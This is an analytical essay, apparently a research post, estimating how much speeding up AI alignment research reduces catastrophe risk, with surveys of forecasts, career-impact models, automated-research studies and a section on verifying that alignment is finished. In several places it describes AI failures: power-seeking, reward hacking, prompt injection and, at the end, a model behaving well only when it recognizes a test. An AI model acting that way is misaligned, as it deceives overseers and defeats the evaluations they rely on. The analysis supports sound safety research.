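Speeding up research that would finish at *t* is worth *u* × f_T(t) times the time saved. Dividing the probability density of catastrophe at *t* by the chance that the research is still unfinished then gives f_T(t). If some danger remains after the research is finished, the true value is lower.

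The experts' forecast rises by 4 points between 2030 and 2050, or about 0.017 points a month. If there is an even chance that alignment is unfinished in 2040, a month is worth at most about 0.033 points for research that finishes that year. That is less than a quarter of the 2040 figure from the same experts' AGI forecast.

The limit does not cover every outcome that alignment researchers fear, because an AI could take permanent control without killing a tenth of humanity. But the experts may also have had in mind some catastrophes unrelated to alignment, such as a war fought with AI weapons.

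### A completion date that almost nobody forecasts

The only survey on the completion date seems to be the small one from London in *Safety timelines*, in which no answer was later than 2037. It dates from 2022 and is now mainly of historical interest. The post did not settle what "solved" meant and asked readers to help define it.

It did suggest asking fifteen recognized experts in AI safety how confident they were that a proposed solution would lead transformative AI to increase human flourishing, provided nobody interfered maliciously. The solution would pass if their confidence averaged above a threshold such as 75%, 85% or 95%. This test would establish when experts *believe* the research is finished, which is the declaration date, D, in the model. A solution that barely passed at 75% would also leave a lot of danger by the experts' own estimate.

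The post's bell curve gave about an 8% chance that alignment had already been solved when the post was written, and about a 15% chance that it would be solved by late 2026. Ruling out a solution in the years that have already passed moves the median from 2037 to about 2039.

Meanwhile, forecasters now expect AI much sooner. The post had put the chance of solving alignment before weakly general AI at 59%. Repeating the comparison with the updated curve and the October forecast on Metaculus gives roughly 10%, though the figure depends on how one extends the forecast beyond its published dates. But this compares a current forecast for AI with an old one for alignment, and the people in London might now expect AI to help them finish sooner.

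The commenter who objected to treating the two dates as independent also argued that progress in alignment is likely to carry over into building AGI, and that an AI takeover would damage humanity's ability to finish the research. The authors agreed that many such effects were possible.

A new survey could avoid the problem by asking for the chance that alignment research will miss the deadline by less than a year. Dividing the answer by 12 would give the approximate value of an extra month, without estimates of either date or how they are related. If missing the deadline meant certain catastrophe and meeting it meant safety, an answer of 6% would mean that an extra month lowers the chance of catastrophe by about half a percentage point.

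Recent commentators have said more about whether the research will be late than about how late it will be. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and Mowshowitz has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it in 2027. Both statements suggest a negative margin but don't give its size, so the completion date is the model's least measured input.

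### Two forecasts and three completion dates

Without a better forecast of when the research will be completed, the value of a month can be calculated for several possible completion dates. In the table, the experts' AGI forecast and the October Metaculus forecast stand in for forecasts of the deadline, and catastrophe is certain if the research is late and does not occur if it is in time. The probability density at each date comes from a log-normal curve for each forecast (a bell curve in the logarithm of the waiting time), which comes within three years of every published quartile.

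| Research finishes in January | Value of a month, Forecasting Research Institute experts | Value of a month, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.06 points | 0.71 points |
| 2037 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2045 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

If the research finishes in 2030, a month is worth about twelve times as much under the Metaculus forecast as under the experts' forecast. If it finishes in 2045, a month is worth more than twice as much under the experts' forecast, because Metaculus forecasters think the deadline will probably have passed by then. If it finishes in 2037, a month is worth the same under both forecasts, although the total risk differs greatly.

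The first row is the least reliable. The experts' curve puts little probability on the next few years, so its figure for 2030 is less than half their average for 2026 to 2039. We can't tell from their published quartiles which of the two figures is closer to what they believe.

If the three completion dates are equally likely, a month is worth 0.14 points under the experts' forecast and 0.32 under the Metaculus forecast. These values differ by a factor of about two, instead of twelve.

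Beliefs about how dangerous a missed deadline would be can matter more than any of these dates. Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. If there is an even chance that alignment will be late, that forecast implies at most a 2% chance of extinction if it is. For research that finishes in 2030, a month would then reduce the risk of extinction by at most 0.014 points instead of 0.71.

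## Published estimates of risk reduced per month or per researcher

A few people have directly estimated how much a researcher or a year of research reduces risk, without forecasting when the alignment work will be finished or when the capability deadline will arrive. Their estimates are in microdooms per career, percentage points per year, years of life, or dollars, so comparing them requires a common unit.

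### Converting between units

In a field of 2,000 equal researchers, one extra researcher-year brings completion forward by 12/2,000, or 0.006 months. If finishing a month earlier removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, that researcher-year removes 0.003 points, or 30 microdooms. In general,

microdooms per researcher-year = 120,000 × (points per month) / (number of researchers).

As before, the value depends on the number of researchers at completion, so if the 2,000 become 4,000 by then, the extra researcher-year is worth 15 microdooms. The formula also fails if much of the work is serial.

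Even the size of the field is uncertain. A 2025 count found about 1,100 people at AI safety organizations, up from about 400 in 2022. An academic objected that the count left out many people who do safety work elsewhere, and a 2026 guess is closer to 2,000.

Converting a figure per career into percentage points per month requires the career length and field size that the estimate assumed. Suppose a ten-year career in a field of 350 people is worth 49 microdooms. That career brings completion forward by 0.34 months, so a month is worth about 0.014 points. In a field of 2,000, the same 49 microdooms would make a month worth 0.08 points.

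Converting a risk estimate into lives or dollars requires further assumptions. With 8 billion people alive, a microdoom is equivalent to 8,000 deaths, and preventing that many through charity at $5,000 each would cost $40 million. Someone who also counts future people, for a total of 90 billion people, would get $450 million from the same risk estimate, about eleven times as much.

### Three models from 2023

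The best-known estimates in microdooms come from three simple models published online in 2023. Their author called them extremely naive and assumed that the existential risk from AI was above 20%.

One model has logarithmic returns. It assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that a field of the ideal size would remove 20 percentage points of risk. The author's result is that one additional career removes 49 microdooms. That figure follows if the logarithm starts from a field of one person:

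20 points × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) = 0.00496 points,

or 49.6 microdooms, which becomes 49 without the fraction.

On this reading, the first 350 people have already removed 10.2 of the 20 points. If the 20 points are instead the reduction from growing the field from 350 people to 100,000, the divisor becomes ln(100,000/350) and the same inputs give 101 microdooms. The author described the 20 points as the reduction between a field of zero and the ideal size, which supports the lower estimate. But a logarithm cannot start at zero, and starting at one person is arbitrary. Starting at ten would give 62 microdooms.

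The answer also goes out of date quickly. With 1,100 people in the field and everything else unchanged, an additional career removes 16 microdooms.

Another model assumes that the 350 people have already removed 10 percentage points of risk, and that a tenth of them are responsible for 90% of that reduction. The mean is 286 microdooms per person, which is the 10 points divided by 350. The median is 31, and even someone better than 90% of the field removes only 269. The mean is the right estimate for people who have no idea how good they will be, but a figure much closer to the median is better for those with reason to think they are ordinary.

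The two models almost agree about the field as a whole. Dividing the logarithmic model's 10.2 points among everyone already working gives an average of 291 microdooms per person, close to the other model's mean of 286. The figure of 49 is much lower because it is the effect of the next person, who adds less under diminishing returns. A donor deciding whether to pay one more salary needs the figure for the next person.

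The simplest model assumes that going from 350 professionals to 10,000 would reduce risk by 10 percentage points, with each additional professional contributing equally, or about 10 microdooms each. The author concluded that an additional professional reduces risk by at least one microdoom in every model.

### One point a year

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from a year of the whole field's research instead of one person's career. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 50% if superintelligence had arrived in 2022. This is a rough guess between 10% and at least 90%. The lower figure is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for the whole century, which allows for a large safety effort. The higher figure assumes nobody had done any alignment work.

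The paper assumes that each year of research removes about one percentage point of risk, so the risk would approach zero after about 50 years. Diminishing returns would slow progress, while a growing field and more relevant AI systems to study would speed it up. The constant rate is a guess that these effects roughly cancel out.

Reducing risk by one percentage point a year is equivalent to 0.083 points a month. Divided among the roughly 400 people in the field in 2022, that is 25 microdooms per researcher per year. If the field had 2,000 people and still reduced risk by only one point a year, the average would be 5 microdooms each.

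The paper uses this figure to assess whether delaying superintelligence is worthwhile. By Ord's estimates, a year's delay adds less than 0.004 percentage points of combined risk from asteroids, natural pandemics, nuclear war and environmental damage. New technologies such as synthetic biology are a stronger reason for haste, because an aligned superintelligence might help people control them. On the paper's numbers, delay stops being worthwhile when a year without superintelligence adds more than about one percentage point of risk from other sources.

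### Two calculations from April 2026

In April 2026, someone spent a couple of hours on three estimates of what an hour of work on AI risk achieves.

| | Low estimate | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Years of research | 20 | 5 |
| Chance that the research helps | 1% | 50% |
| Risk removed if it does | 1 point | 5 points |
| Life saved per year of one person's work | about 40 years | about 1 million years |

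The high estimate had people living until the end of the universe, and the author gave up on calculating it.

In the low estimate, the field removes an expected 100 microdooms in 200,000 researcher-years, or 0.0005 microdooms per researcher-year. In the best guess, it removes 25,000 in 12,500 researcher-years, or 2 microdooms per researcher-year. The best guess is 4,000 times higher because it assumes 250 times the expected benefit from a quarter as many researchers working for a quarter as many years. The published figures differ by a further factor of six because the best guess also assumes longer lives, a growing population and an earlier extinction.

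A reader asked whether most safety researchers work on preventing extinction or only on making products safe. The author replied that anyone who thought only 200 of the 2,000 were doing worthwhile work could adjust the numbers. Under the best guess, a year of work by one of those 200 would then avert 20 microdooms, and a year by any of the others would avert none.

A first-year university student choosing a career made a more detailed calculation that month, with inputs meant to be pessimistic.

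| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe this century | 0.75% |
| Fall in that risk with each doubling of total research | 5% of the risk |
| Working years between graduation and AGI | 3.6 |
| Productivity compared with the average researcher | 30% for two years, then 70% |
| Total research by the field | 15,000 researcher-years |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% |
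| People at stake, including future people | 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through charity | $4,000 |

By this estimate, the student's career in AI safety would do as much good as $13.6 million given to the charities that save lives most cheaply. At $4,000 a life, that money would save 3,400 lives. Dividing 3,400 by 90 billion gives 0.038 microdooms for the whole career, or about 0.01 a year.

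The inputs give only about half as much if the 5% applies to the student's own small addition to the total. The calculation may instead have divided the field's whole benefit equally among researchers, which again confuses the average researcher's contribution with the next one's.

The student had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. In May a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%, and that 0.75% was lower than any individual member's forecast. The student had used an AI model to find sources and could not remember where the number came from. The article now has a warning at the top that other numbers in it are probably wrong too, and that the article shows only what skeptical assumptions imply.

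Replacing only the 0.75% with 25% multiplies the result by 33, to about $450 million, or 1.3 microdooms over the career. The mistake made the student's case for safety research look weaker than it was. The 5% per doubling is a much less certain input, which the student trusted least and nobody has measured.

### Greenblatt's plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations, each with less political will behind safety than the one before:

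- In plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled rise in AI capability.
- In plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years.
- In plan C, the leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety, and aims to hand the work over to AI systems quickly, even if the arrangement is makeshift.
- In plan D, a small team inside a company has a limited amount of computing power and little support from anyone else.
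- In plan E, almost nobody is trying, so the most useful thing to do is to build political will.

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under plan A and 75% under plan E, with the other plans in between. If plan E provides no extra time, the ten years in plan A correspond to a 68 percentage point drop in risk, or an average of 0.57 points a month. In a field of 2,000 people, that would be 34 microdooms per researcher-year.

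Individual months can differ widely from the average. If each month removed the same percentage of the remaining risk, the first month would reduce risk by 1.5 points and the last by 0.14. Bostrom instead expects the fastest progress in the weeks or months after systems capable of AGI first exist, because researchers can then test those systems directly. He expects fairly fast progress for about another year and much slower progress after that.

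A more serious problem is that the plans differ in much more than time. Governments that cooperate for ten years would presumably also pay for more research, inspect AI companies and stop reckless ones. Suppose the same determination without the extra time would lower the risk from 75% to 45%. The ten years would then account for only 38 percentage points of the reduction, or 0.32 points a month.

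No single division of the 68 points between time and political will is correct, because the split also depends on which is added first. Ten extra years might remove very little risk if developers ignore safety, as in plan E, but could remove a great deal if people were determined to use them. Isolating the value of a month would require comparing two worlds with the same governments, companies and budgets but different deadlines.

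A newer proposal, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, combines time and political will in the same way. In *AI 2040*, which also calls its recommendation "Plan A", the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the delay is meant to help with several problems, including loss of control of AI, governments having too little time to respond, and the concentration of power in a few companies and countries. Any reduction in risk would therefore come partly from work unrelated to alignment.

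Greenblatt thinks people should mainly work on plans C and D, even though plan A has the lowest risk. The value of such work depends on how likely it is to change which plan happens, and on how well that plan goes. For example, raising the chance of plan A instead of plan E by 1 in 10,000 would be worth 68 microdooms.

### The estimates side by side

The table converts each estimate to microdooms per researcher-year. The conversion assumes ten-year careers for the 2023 models and 2,000 researchers for the two estimates based on time.

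| Estimate | Date | Original result | Microdooms per researcher-year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* | 2022 | 1 point per year of research | 5 | Risk falls in a straight line from 50% |
| Logarithmic model | 2023 | 49 microdooms per career | 5 | 100,000 people would remove 20 points |
| Average share of the credit | 2023 | 286 microdooms per career | 29 | 350 people have removed 10 points |
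| Linear model | 2023 | 10 microdooms per career | 1 | Growth to 10,000 people removes 10 points |
| Greenblatt, plan E to plan A | October 2025 | 68 points over ten years | 34 | The whole difference is due to time |
| Value of an hour, low estimate | April 2026 | 40 years of life per year of work | 0.0005 | The field has a 1% chance of removing 1 point |
| Value of an hour, best guess | April 2026 | 1 million years of life per year of work | 2 | The field has a 50% chance of removing 5 points |
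| Student's career, as published | April 2026 | $13.6 million per career | 0.01 | The risk is 0.75% |
| Student's career, with the risk corrected | May 2026 | About $450 million per career (recalculated) | 0.35 | The risk is 25% |

For comparison, Benson-Tilsen's rule of thumb of a third to a half of a percentage point a year gives about 2 microdooms. The two forecast densities for research that finishes in 2030 give between 4 and 43 microdooms.

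Most of the spread between the estimates comes from one input, the total risk that research can remove, which ranges from an expected 0.01 points in the low estimate of April 2026 to 68 points in the comparison of Greenblatt's plans. None of the estimates derives this number from evidence about what research has achieved. Doubling the removable risk doubles the value of a researcher-year, so a reader who prefers a different number can scale the result.

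In the logarithmic model, the average effect per researcher and the effect of the next researcher differ by a factor of about six. The student's allowances for the next researcher's inexperience and for work that others would have done reduce the corrected figure by a factor of seven, from 2.5 to 0.35 microdooms per researcher-year.

A later AGI date also shifts the best use of effort from immediate research toward building up the field. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that a later date gives people more time to improve their plans. The student's 3.6-year career leaves little time for that, so it would be a poor guide to a career that lasted until 2045.

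### When the effect could be negative

Every estimate in the table is positive because each one assumes that safety research reduces risk. A commenter on the student's calculation considered its biggest omission to be the possibility that safety research does harm. The commenter thinks that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, and that work on today's models may take people away from problems that matter more for superintelligence.

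The student suggested including a 90% chance that each doubling of research lowers the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. On average the risk then falls by 8%, so the value of a career drops by only a fifth. The harmful case would have to raise the risk by 90% per doubling to cancel the benefit.

A small chance of ordinary harm therefore barely changes the average, but a small chance of a very large harm could reverse its sign. Some people think early warnings about AI risk helped lead to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. If that brought the deadline a year closer, the field would have to save a year of alignment work to restore the margin. Researchers may also exaggerate their progress to protect their jobs and reputations, which could make governments and companies too confident to act.

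Safety methods can also lead developers to take more risks, as in the earlier case of a company that deploys its system once the risk falls to 5%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that selfish actors who value their own survival would accept more risk than is rational for humanity as a whole, so spreading safety techniques among them may not reduce the total risk.

A month gained by pausing AI development could have negative value, even if a month of the same research without a pause would have been useful. Bostrom lists ways a pause could do harm, such as pushing AI work into secret or military projects. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, ending it could bring a sudden jump in capability that was more dangerous than steady progress.

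### How much agreement is worth

Several estimates in the table lie between 1 and 5 microdooms per researcher-year, but the three models from 2023 are not independent. They have the same author and rely on similar guesses about how much risk research can remove. If the true amount were a hundred times smaller, all three results would still agree with one another but be a hundred times too high.

Estimates by different people can also share inputs. The student took the 5% per doubling from a comment on another career estimate, published in 2022. The commenter had proposed 5–10% because that estimate used the average researcher's contribution in place of the next researcher's. Users of an online calculator based on Cotton-Barratt's method must also guess how much of the risk a doubling of the field would avert. One of them replied that this question was still too hard to answer.

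With the risk corrected and the personal allowances removed, the student's estimate is 2.5 microdooms, very close to the 2 microdooms in the other April calculation. The match is a little more informative because the two calculations share no obvious source for their main inputs. But they match because both imply that the field will remove a few percentage points of risk (about 3.7 in one and 2.5 in the other), and both figures are guesses about the most uncertain input.

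Greenblatt's plan A has the same name and ten-year delay as the plan in *AI 2040*. His 75% risk under plan E is also the figure that the AI Futures Project used in August 2026 for development at full speed, and Gan then built that figure into his models. The three uses of 75% should not count as three separate forecasts.

Repetition can also make a nonexistent source seem real. The student had also cited a Samotsvety forecast of AGI from January 2026. The member who corrected the risk figure knew of no such forecast, but found several articles that mentioned it, all linking to the group's forecast from January 2023.

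## What measurements of research speed show

The estimates above treat the amount of research as the number of people multiplied by the years they work. AI systems now do part of the work, so the rate of alignment research, *r* in the basic model, also depends on how much they add.

### Agents working towards a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents retrained small language models to remove ten known faults. The faults were agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy), obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection), seeking power, lying under pressure, making claims a source does not support, social bias, revealing private information, exploiting loopholes in a goal (reward hacking) and concealing uncertainty.

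For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again.

The score came from three to five public tests of each fault. On each test, it measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the retrained model had closed:

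(new result − original result) / (1 − original result).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalizes a method that does poorly on one test. Closing 80% of the gap on two tests and 5% on a third gives a score of 32%, whereas an ordinary average would give 55%. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

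According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For each fault, their top methods also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea, which Chen and colleagues then carried out. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

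Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours to get ahead.

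The size of the agents' lead also depends on which people they are compared with. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six people's proposals closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human method.

Five agents working for 6.4 hours each put in a total of 32 hours, while the people had up to 34 hours per fault. Counted by total hours worked, the agents were not much faster at reaching the same score. But they were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the cost of chips, compared with $150 for a researcher.

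Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improve an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten faults, close to the 72% closed by the version Anthropic released. However, the agent had been trying to do well on this same audit.

An earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also found that agents outperformed human researchers. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and again could measure their progress with a score.

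### Agents on open questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), Opus 4.8 did much worse on questions without a score. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agent could not look up the answers. One paper was about how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyzes tables is given data unlike its training data.

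For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and rented chips. One of the original authors then graded its paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agent did all the engineering without help. It fixed problems with its chips, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The reviewers thought its first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

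In both cases the agent gave up its most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. On the persona question, it stopped exploring after five of the roughly 42 hours it had planned. When AI reviewers criticized its drafts, it narrowed its claims and added caveats instead of trying a different approach. It also left more than half of its model budget unspent, so Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped.

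They repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw mostly the same failures. But two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they acknowledge could have affected the study. They plan to repeat it with newer models and more papers.

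### How much faster people work

Randomized trials give the best evidence of how much AI tools speed people up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) had programmers list tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the speed-up factor, the average time without AI divided by the average time with it, was about 0.84.

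METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for programmers from the first trial (a speedup factor of 1.22) and 4% less for new recruits (a factor of 1.04), but both results are consistent with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gains were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

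These trials covered programming, which is only part of research. In April 2026, *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* described controlled evaluation of AI-assisted research as still lacking. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) studied twelve researchers during a 100-minute session but had no group working without AI, so its results don't show how much AI changed their speed.

People's own estimates are higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The answers differ partly because people use AI for quick tasks that matter little, such as building an interactive display of their data. Value is the relevant measure for the model, since such tasks complete little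 of W.

Even the estimates of value may be too high, because programmers in the first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points. METR (2026) also estimated from seven employees' records that AI cut the time they spent on tasks where they used it by a factor of 1.5 to 13, but its author believes their overall gain was much smaller.

In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher wrote that 6 to 12 months of better tools, without better models, could make his research three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier. He was developing a way to break neural networks into simpler parts, and spent much of his time running small experiments, examining the results and running more. AI agents could do several rounds of this on their own.

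Two months later he lowered the estimate for his current work to 1.5 to 2 times. His team had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to judge. He still thought the original estimate was right for the earlier stage. A speed-up measured early in a project may therefore not last, which is a problem for any forecast that applies one multiplier to all the remaining work.

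Chen and colleagues expect a similar slowdown in automated alignment research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each idea took half an hour of training to test, but harder faults may appear only when a model works for days.

### How much of W has a score

None of these studies measures what share of W the researchers or agents completed. Closing 85% of the gap on deception tests for one small model does not complete 85% of the research on deception, let alone on alignment as a whole.

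The share of the remaining work that agents can do may matter more than how fast they do it. In the first example, a field of 100 people has 400 of its 1,000 researcher-years left in January 2033, which would take four years. Suppose 60% of that work can be scored reliably, and agents can do that part ten times as fast as the whole field could. The agents would finish their 240 researcher-years in about three months, but the people would need 1.6 years for the other 160, so even infinitely fast agents would not bring completion forward.

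If only 20% of the work has a score, the people need 3.2 years for the other 80%. Agents could attempt that part too, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that their results might look convincing but contain critical errors that nobody notices.

### When both kinds of research speed up

AI also speeds up capabilities research. Some alignment researchers argue that if it helps both fields equally, a field that is behind when automation arrives will stay behind.

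If AI speeds up alignment and capability research equally, alignment research that would have missed the deadline still misses it, though by less time. Suppose that without automation, alignment would be complete in year 10 and the deadline would fall in year 8. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast from year 6, the deadline comes at 6.2 years and alignment is complete at 6.4. The delay shrinks from two years to about ten weeks.

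An equal multiplier speeds up both fields by the same factor, so it never changes which one finishes first. A month of work saved before automation therefore keeps its full value, even though it brings completion forward by only three days. In the earlier example with two bell curves, that month is still worth 0.61 percentage points.

A pause in capabilities research is much more valuable when alignment research is faster. If capabilities research stops for a month while alignment research continues at ten times its old speed, the field does work that would have taken ten months before. In the bell-curve example, that raises the chance of finishing in time by about 6.3 percentage points.

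If AI speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research, the alignment work can finish before the deadline. How much more it must speed up alignment depends on when automation starts. The table is based on the same assumption as above, that without AI's help the work would finish in year 10 and the deadline would come in year 8.

| Automation starts in year | Alignment work left, at the old speed | Capabilities work left, at the old speed | Alignment must speed up more by a factor of |
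|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 years | 6 years | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

One reason to expect such an advantage is that capabilities research may depend more on chips, which AI researchers cannot replace with their own labor. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, they are √8, or about 2.83, times as productive under a standard economic formula.

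Kwa then used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that raises the gain in labor to the power of 0.55, because chips contribute the rest. That makes AI research as a whole only 1.77 times as fast. If alignment research needed no chips, it would speed up by the full factor of 2.83, which is 1.6 times the speedup for AI research as a whole. This advantage would be enough if automation started in year 4, but not if it started in year 6.

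The true advantage is probably smaller, because alignment researchers also need chips. Kwa thinks a gain of about 2.5 is more likely than 2.83, partly because AI may write longer code for the same purpose. He says others at METR disagree with his conclusions.

There are also reasons to expect capabilities research to speed up more. Its results are often easier to measure, which gives agents a score to work towards, and companies have a stronger commercial reason to automate it. Chen and colleagues suggest that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback is harder to get. None of the studies so far compares the two kinds of research, so they do not show which effect is larger.

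Alignment researchers could also get the same help before capabilities researchers do. While only they have it, they gain on capabilities at a rate equal to the multiplier minus one. To make up a two-year lag, they would need a head start of 2.7 months with a multiplier of ten, or two years with a multiplier of two.

A company could give safety research a head start by giving each new model to its safety researchers first. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, its safety researchers would gain 18 weeks of work at the old speed if the model made their research ten times as fast, but two weeks if it only doubled their speed.

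### Whether early human work still counts

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 online post, describes two ways to think about whether alignment research by people is worth doing now if AI will do most of it later. In the additive view, people do some of the research, AI does the rest, and only the total matters. In the multiplicative view, people direct and judge the AI's work, so the more they already understand, the more useful research they can get from it.

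Suppose alignment needs 10,000 researcher-years of work. People have done 600 by the time automation arrives, and AI then does the equivalent of 10,000 a year. In the additive view, the remaining 9,400 take a little over 11 months. One more researcher-year of human work before automation would finish the job 1/10,000 of a year sooner, or about 53 minutes.

For the multiplicative view, suppose the AI's speed is proportional to the human work done before it arrives. With 600 researcher-years done, its speed is again 10,000 researcher-years a year, so the work is completed at the same time as before. But one more human researcher-year would now raise the AI's speed by 1/600 as well as reducing the work left. Together, these effects bring completion forward by about 14.6 hours, almost 17 times as much as in the additive view.

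In this version, the ratio between the two values is W divided by the work people have already done. The choice of view therefore matters most when AI will do nearly all of the research. If people had already done half of it, early work would be worth only twice as much in the multiplicative view as in the other.

A commenter on the post doubted that expert supervision would limit AI research for long. He thought people should instead develop better ways to check and control AI, so that they could use stronger models safely on every research problem. The post's author replied that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe well enough to know whether such methods keep it constant. Another commenter supported the multiplicative view from experience, saying that AI was useful mainly on questions he could almost answer himself, because he could then recognize a wrong answer.

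The experiments by Chen and colleagues give some support to each view. They started 30 runs from human ideas and let agents choose their own direction in another 30. The results were similar, so current human guidance added little on those tasks. But the score on sycophancy fell from 29% to 21% when the researchers removed the agents' initial survey of published research. Earlier human work may still have made the agents more productive, although this comparison used only one run with the survey and one without.

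Human supervision might add more on open questions like those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Their agent had the technical skills to run experiments, but it chose poor datasets and stayed with weak ideas. An expert could have pointed out these mistakes on the first day. The researchers deliberately gave the agent no such advice, so the study does not show how much a supervisor would have improved its work.

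## Knowing when the research is finished

An AI system can pass every test its developers have and still fail later. It may become more capable after the tests, or gain real power and expect nobody to notice what it does. A king choosing an heir has the same problem, because he can watch the candidates only while he still holds the throne, when they all have a reason to behave well. Researchers might therefore finish the work without knowing it, or think they have finished when they haven't.

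The basic model ignores this by assuming that the declaration date D, on which people judge the research finished, is the same as the completion date S. Without that assumption, success requires

S ≤ D ≤ T.

If D comes before S, people rely on an unfinished method, and a later deadline would not have saved them. If D comes after T, dangerous systems arrive before people trust the method enough to insist on it, even if it already exists. (A late declaration does no harm if developers would have used the method anyway.)

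Checking the research delays D just as unfinished research does. In the example with completion expected in year 10 and the deadline in year 8, the chance of being in time was 34%. If researchers need another year to confirm that they have finished, that chance falls to 27%. Shortening the check by a month then raises it by 0.56 percentage points, the same as completing the research a month earlier.

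Researchers could skip the check and declare the research finished as soon as they think it is. If they are wrong a fifth of the time and cannot correct the mistake, the probability of success is 80% of 34%, also about 27%. A year of perfect checking is therefore worthwhile in this example only if more than about a fifth of unchecked declarations would be premature.

In the worst case, nobody can tell how far the research has got, and people have to choose the date D in advance. The best choice is then shortly after year 8, when there is a 33% chance that the research is finished and a 47% chance that the deadline has not come. The chance of both is 15%. Not knowing when the research is finished lowers the chance of success as much as finishing three years later would. Speeding up the research by a month also raises the chance of success by less, 0.36 percentage points instead of 0.61, because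 it helps only if the research would otherwise have finished just after the chosen date.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose researchers think there is a 30% chance that their method is finished. They have a test that a finished method passes 95% of the time and an unfinished one passes 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability that the method is finished to

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 50%.

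Passing a second, independent test raises it to 71%, and passing a third raises it to 85%. Failing the first test would have lowered it to 3%.

Passing a second or third test is much weaker evidence that a method is finished if the tests share a blind spot. Suppose 35% of unfinished methods have a fault that none of the tests can detect, and the other 65% pass each test about 8% of the time. An unfinished method still passes any single test 40% of the time, but a second pass now raises the probability that the method is finished only from 50% to 52%. Even if finished methods always passed, no number of these tests could raise that probability above 55%.

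A pass is also weaker evidence if researchers keep revising a method until it passes. Suppose they try five versions that differ only superficially, and each has an independent 40% chance of passing if the method is unfinished. At least one version of an unfinished method will then pass 92% of the time. Someone who hears only that a version passed should raise the probability that the method is finished from 30% to 32%.

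Automated research makes this problem worse because agents can try far more versions than people can. Hidden tests, such as the ones Chen and colleagues kept from their agents, help, but they lose their value once researchers use the results to choose among methods.

### Systems that recognize tests

A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it would pass every test it recognizes. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

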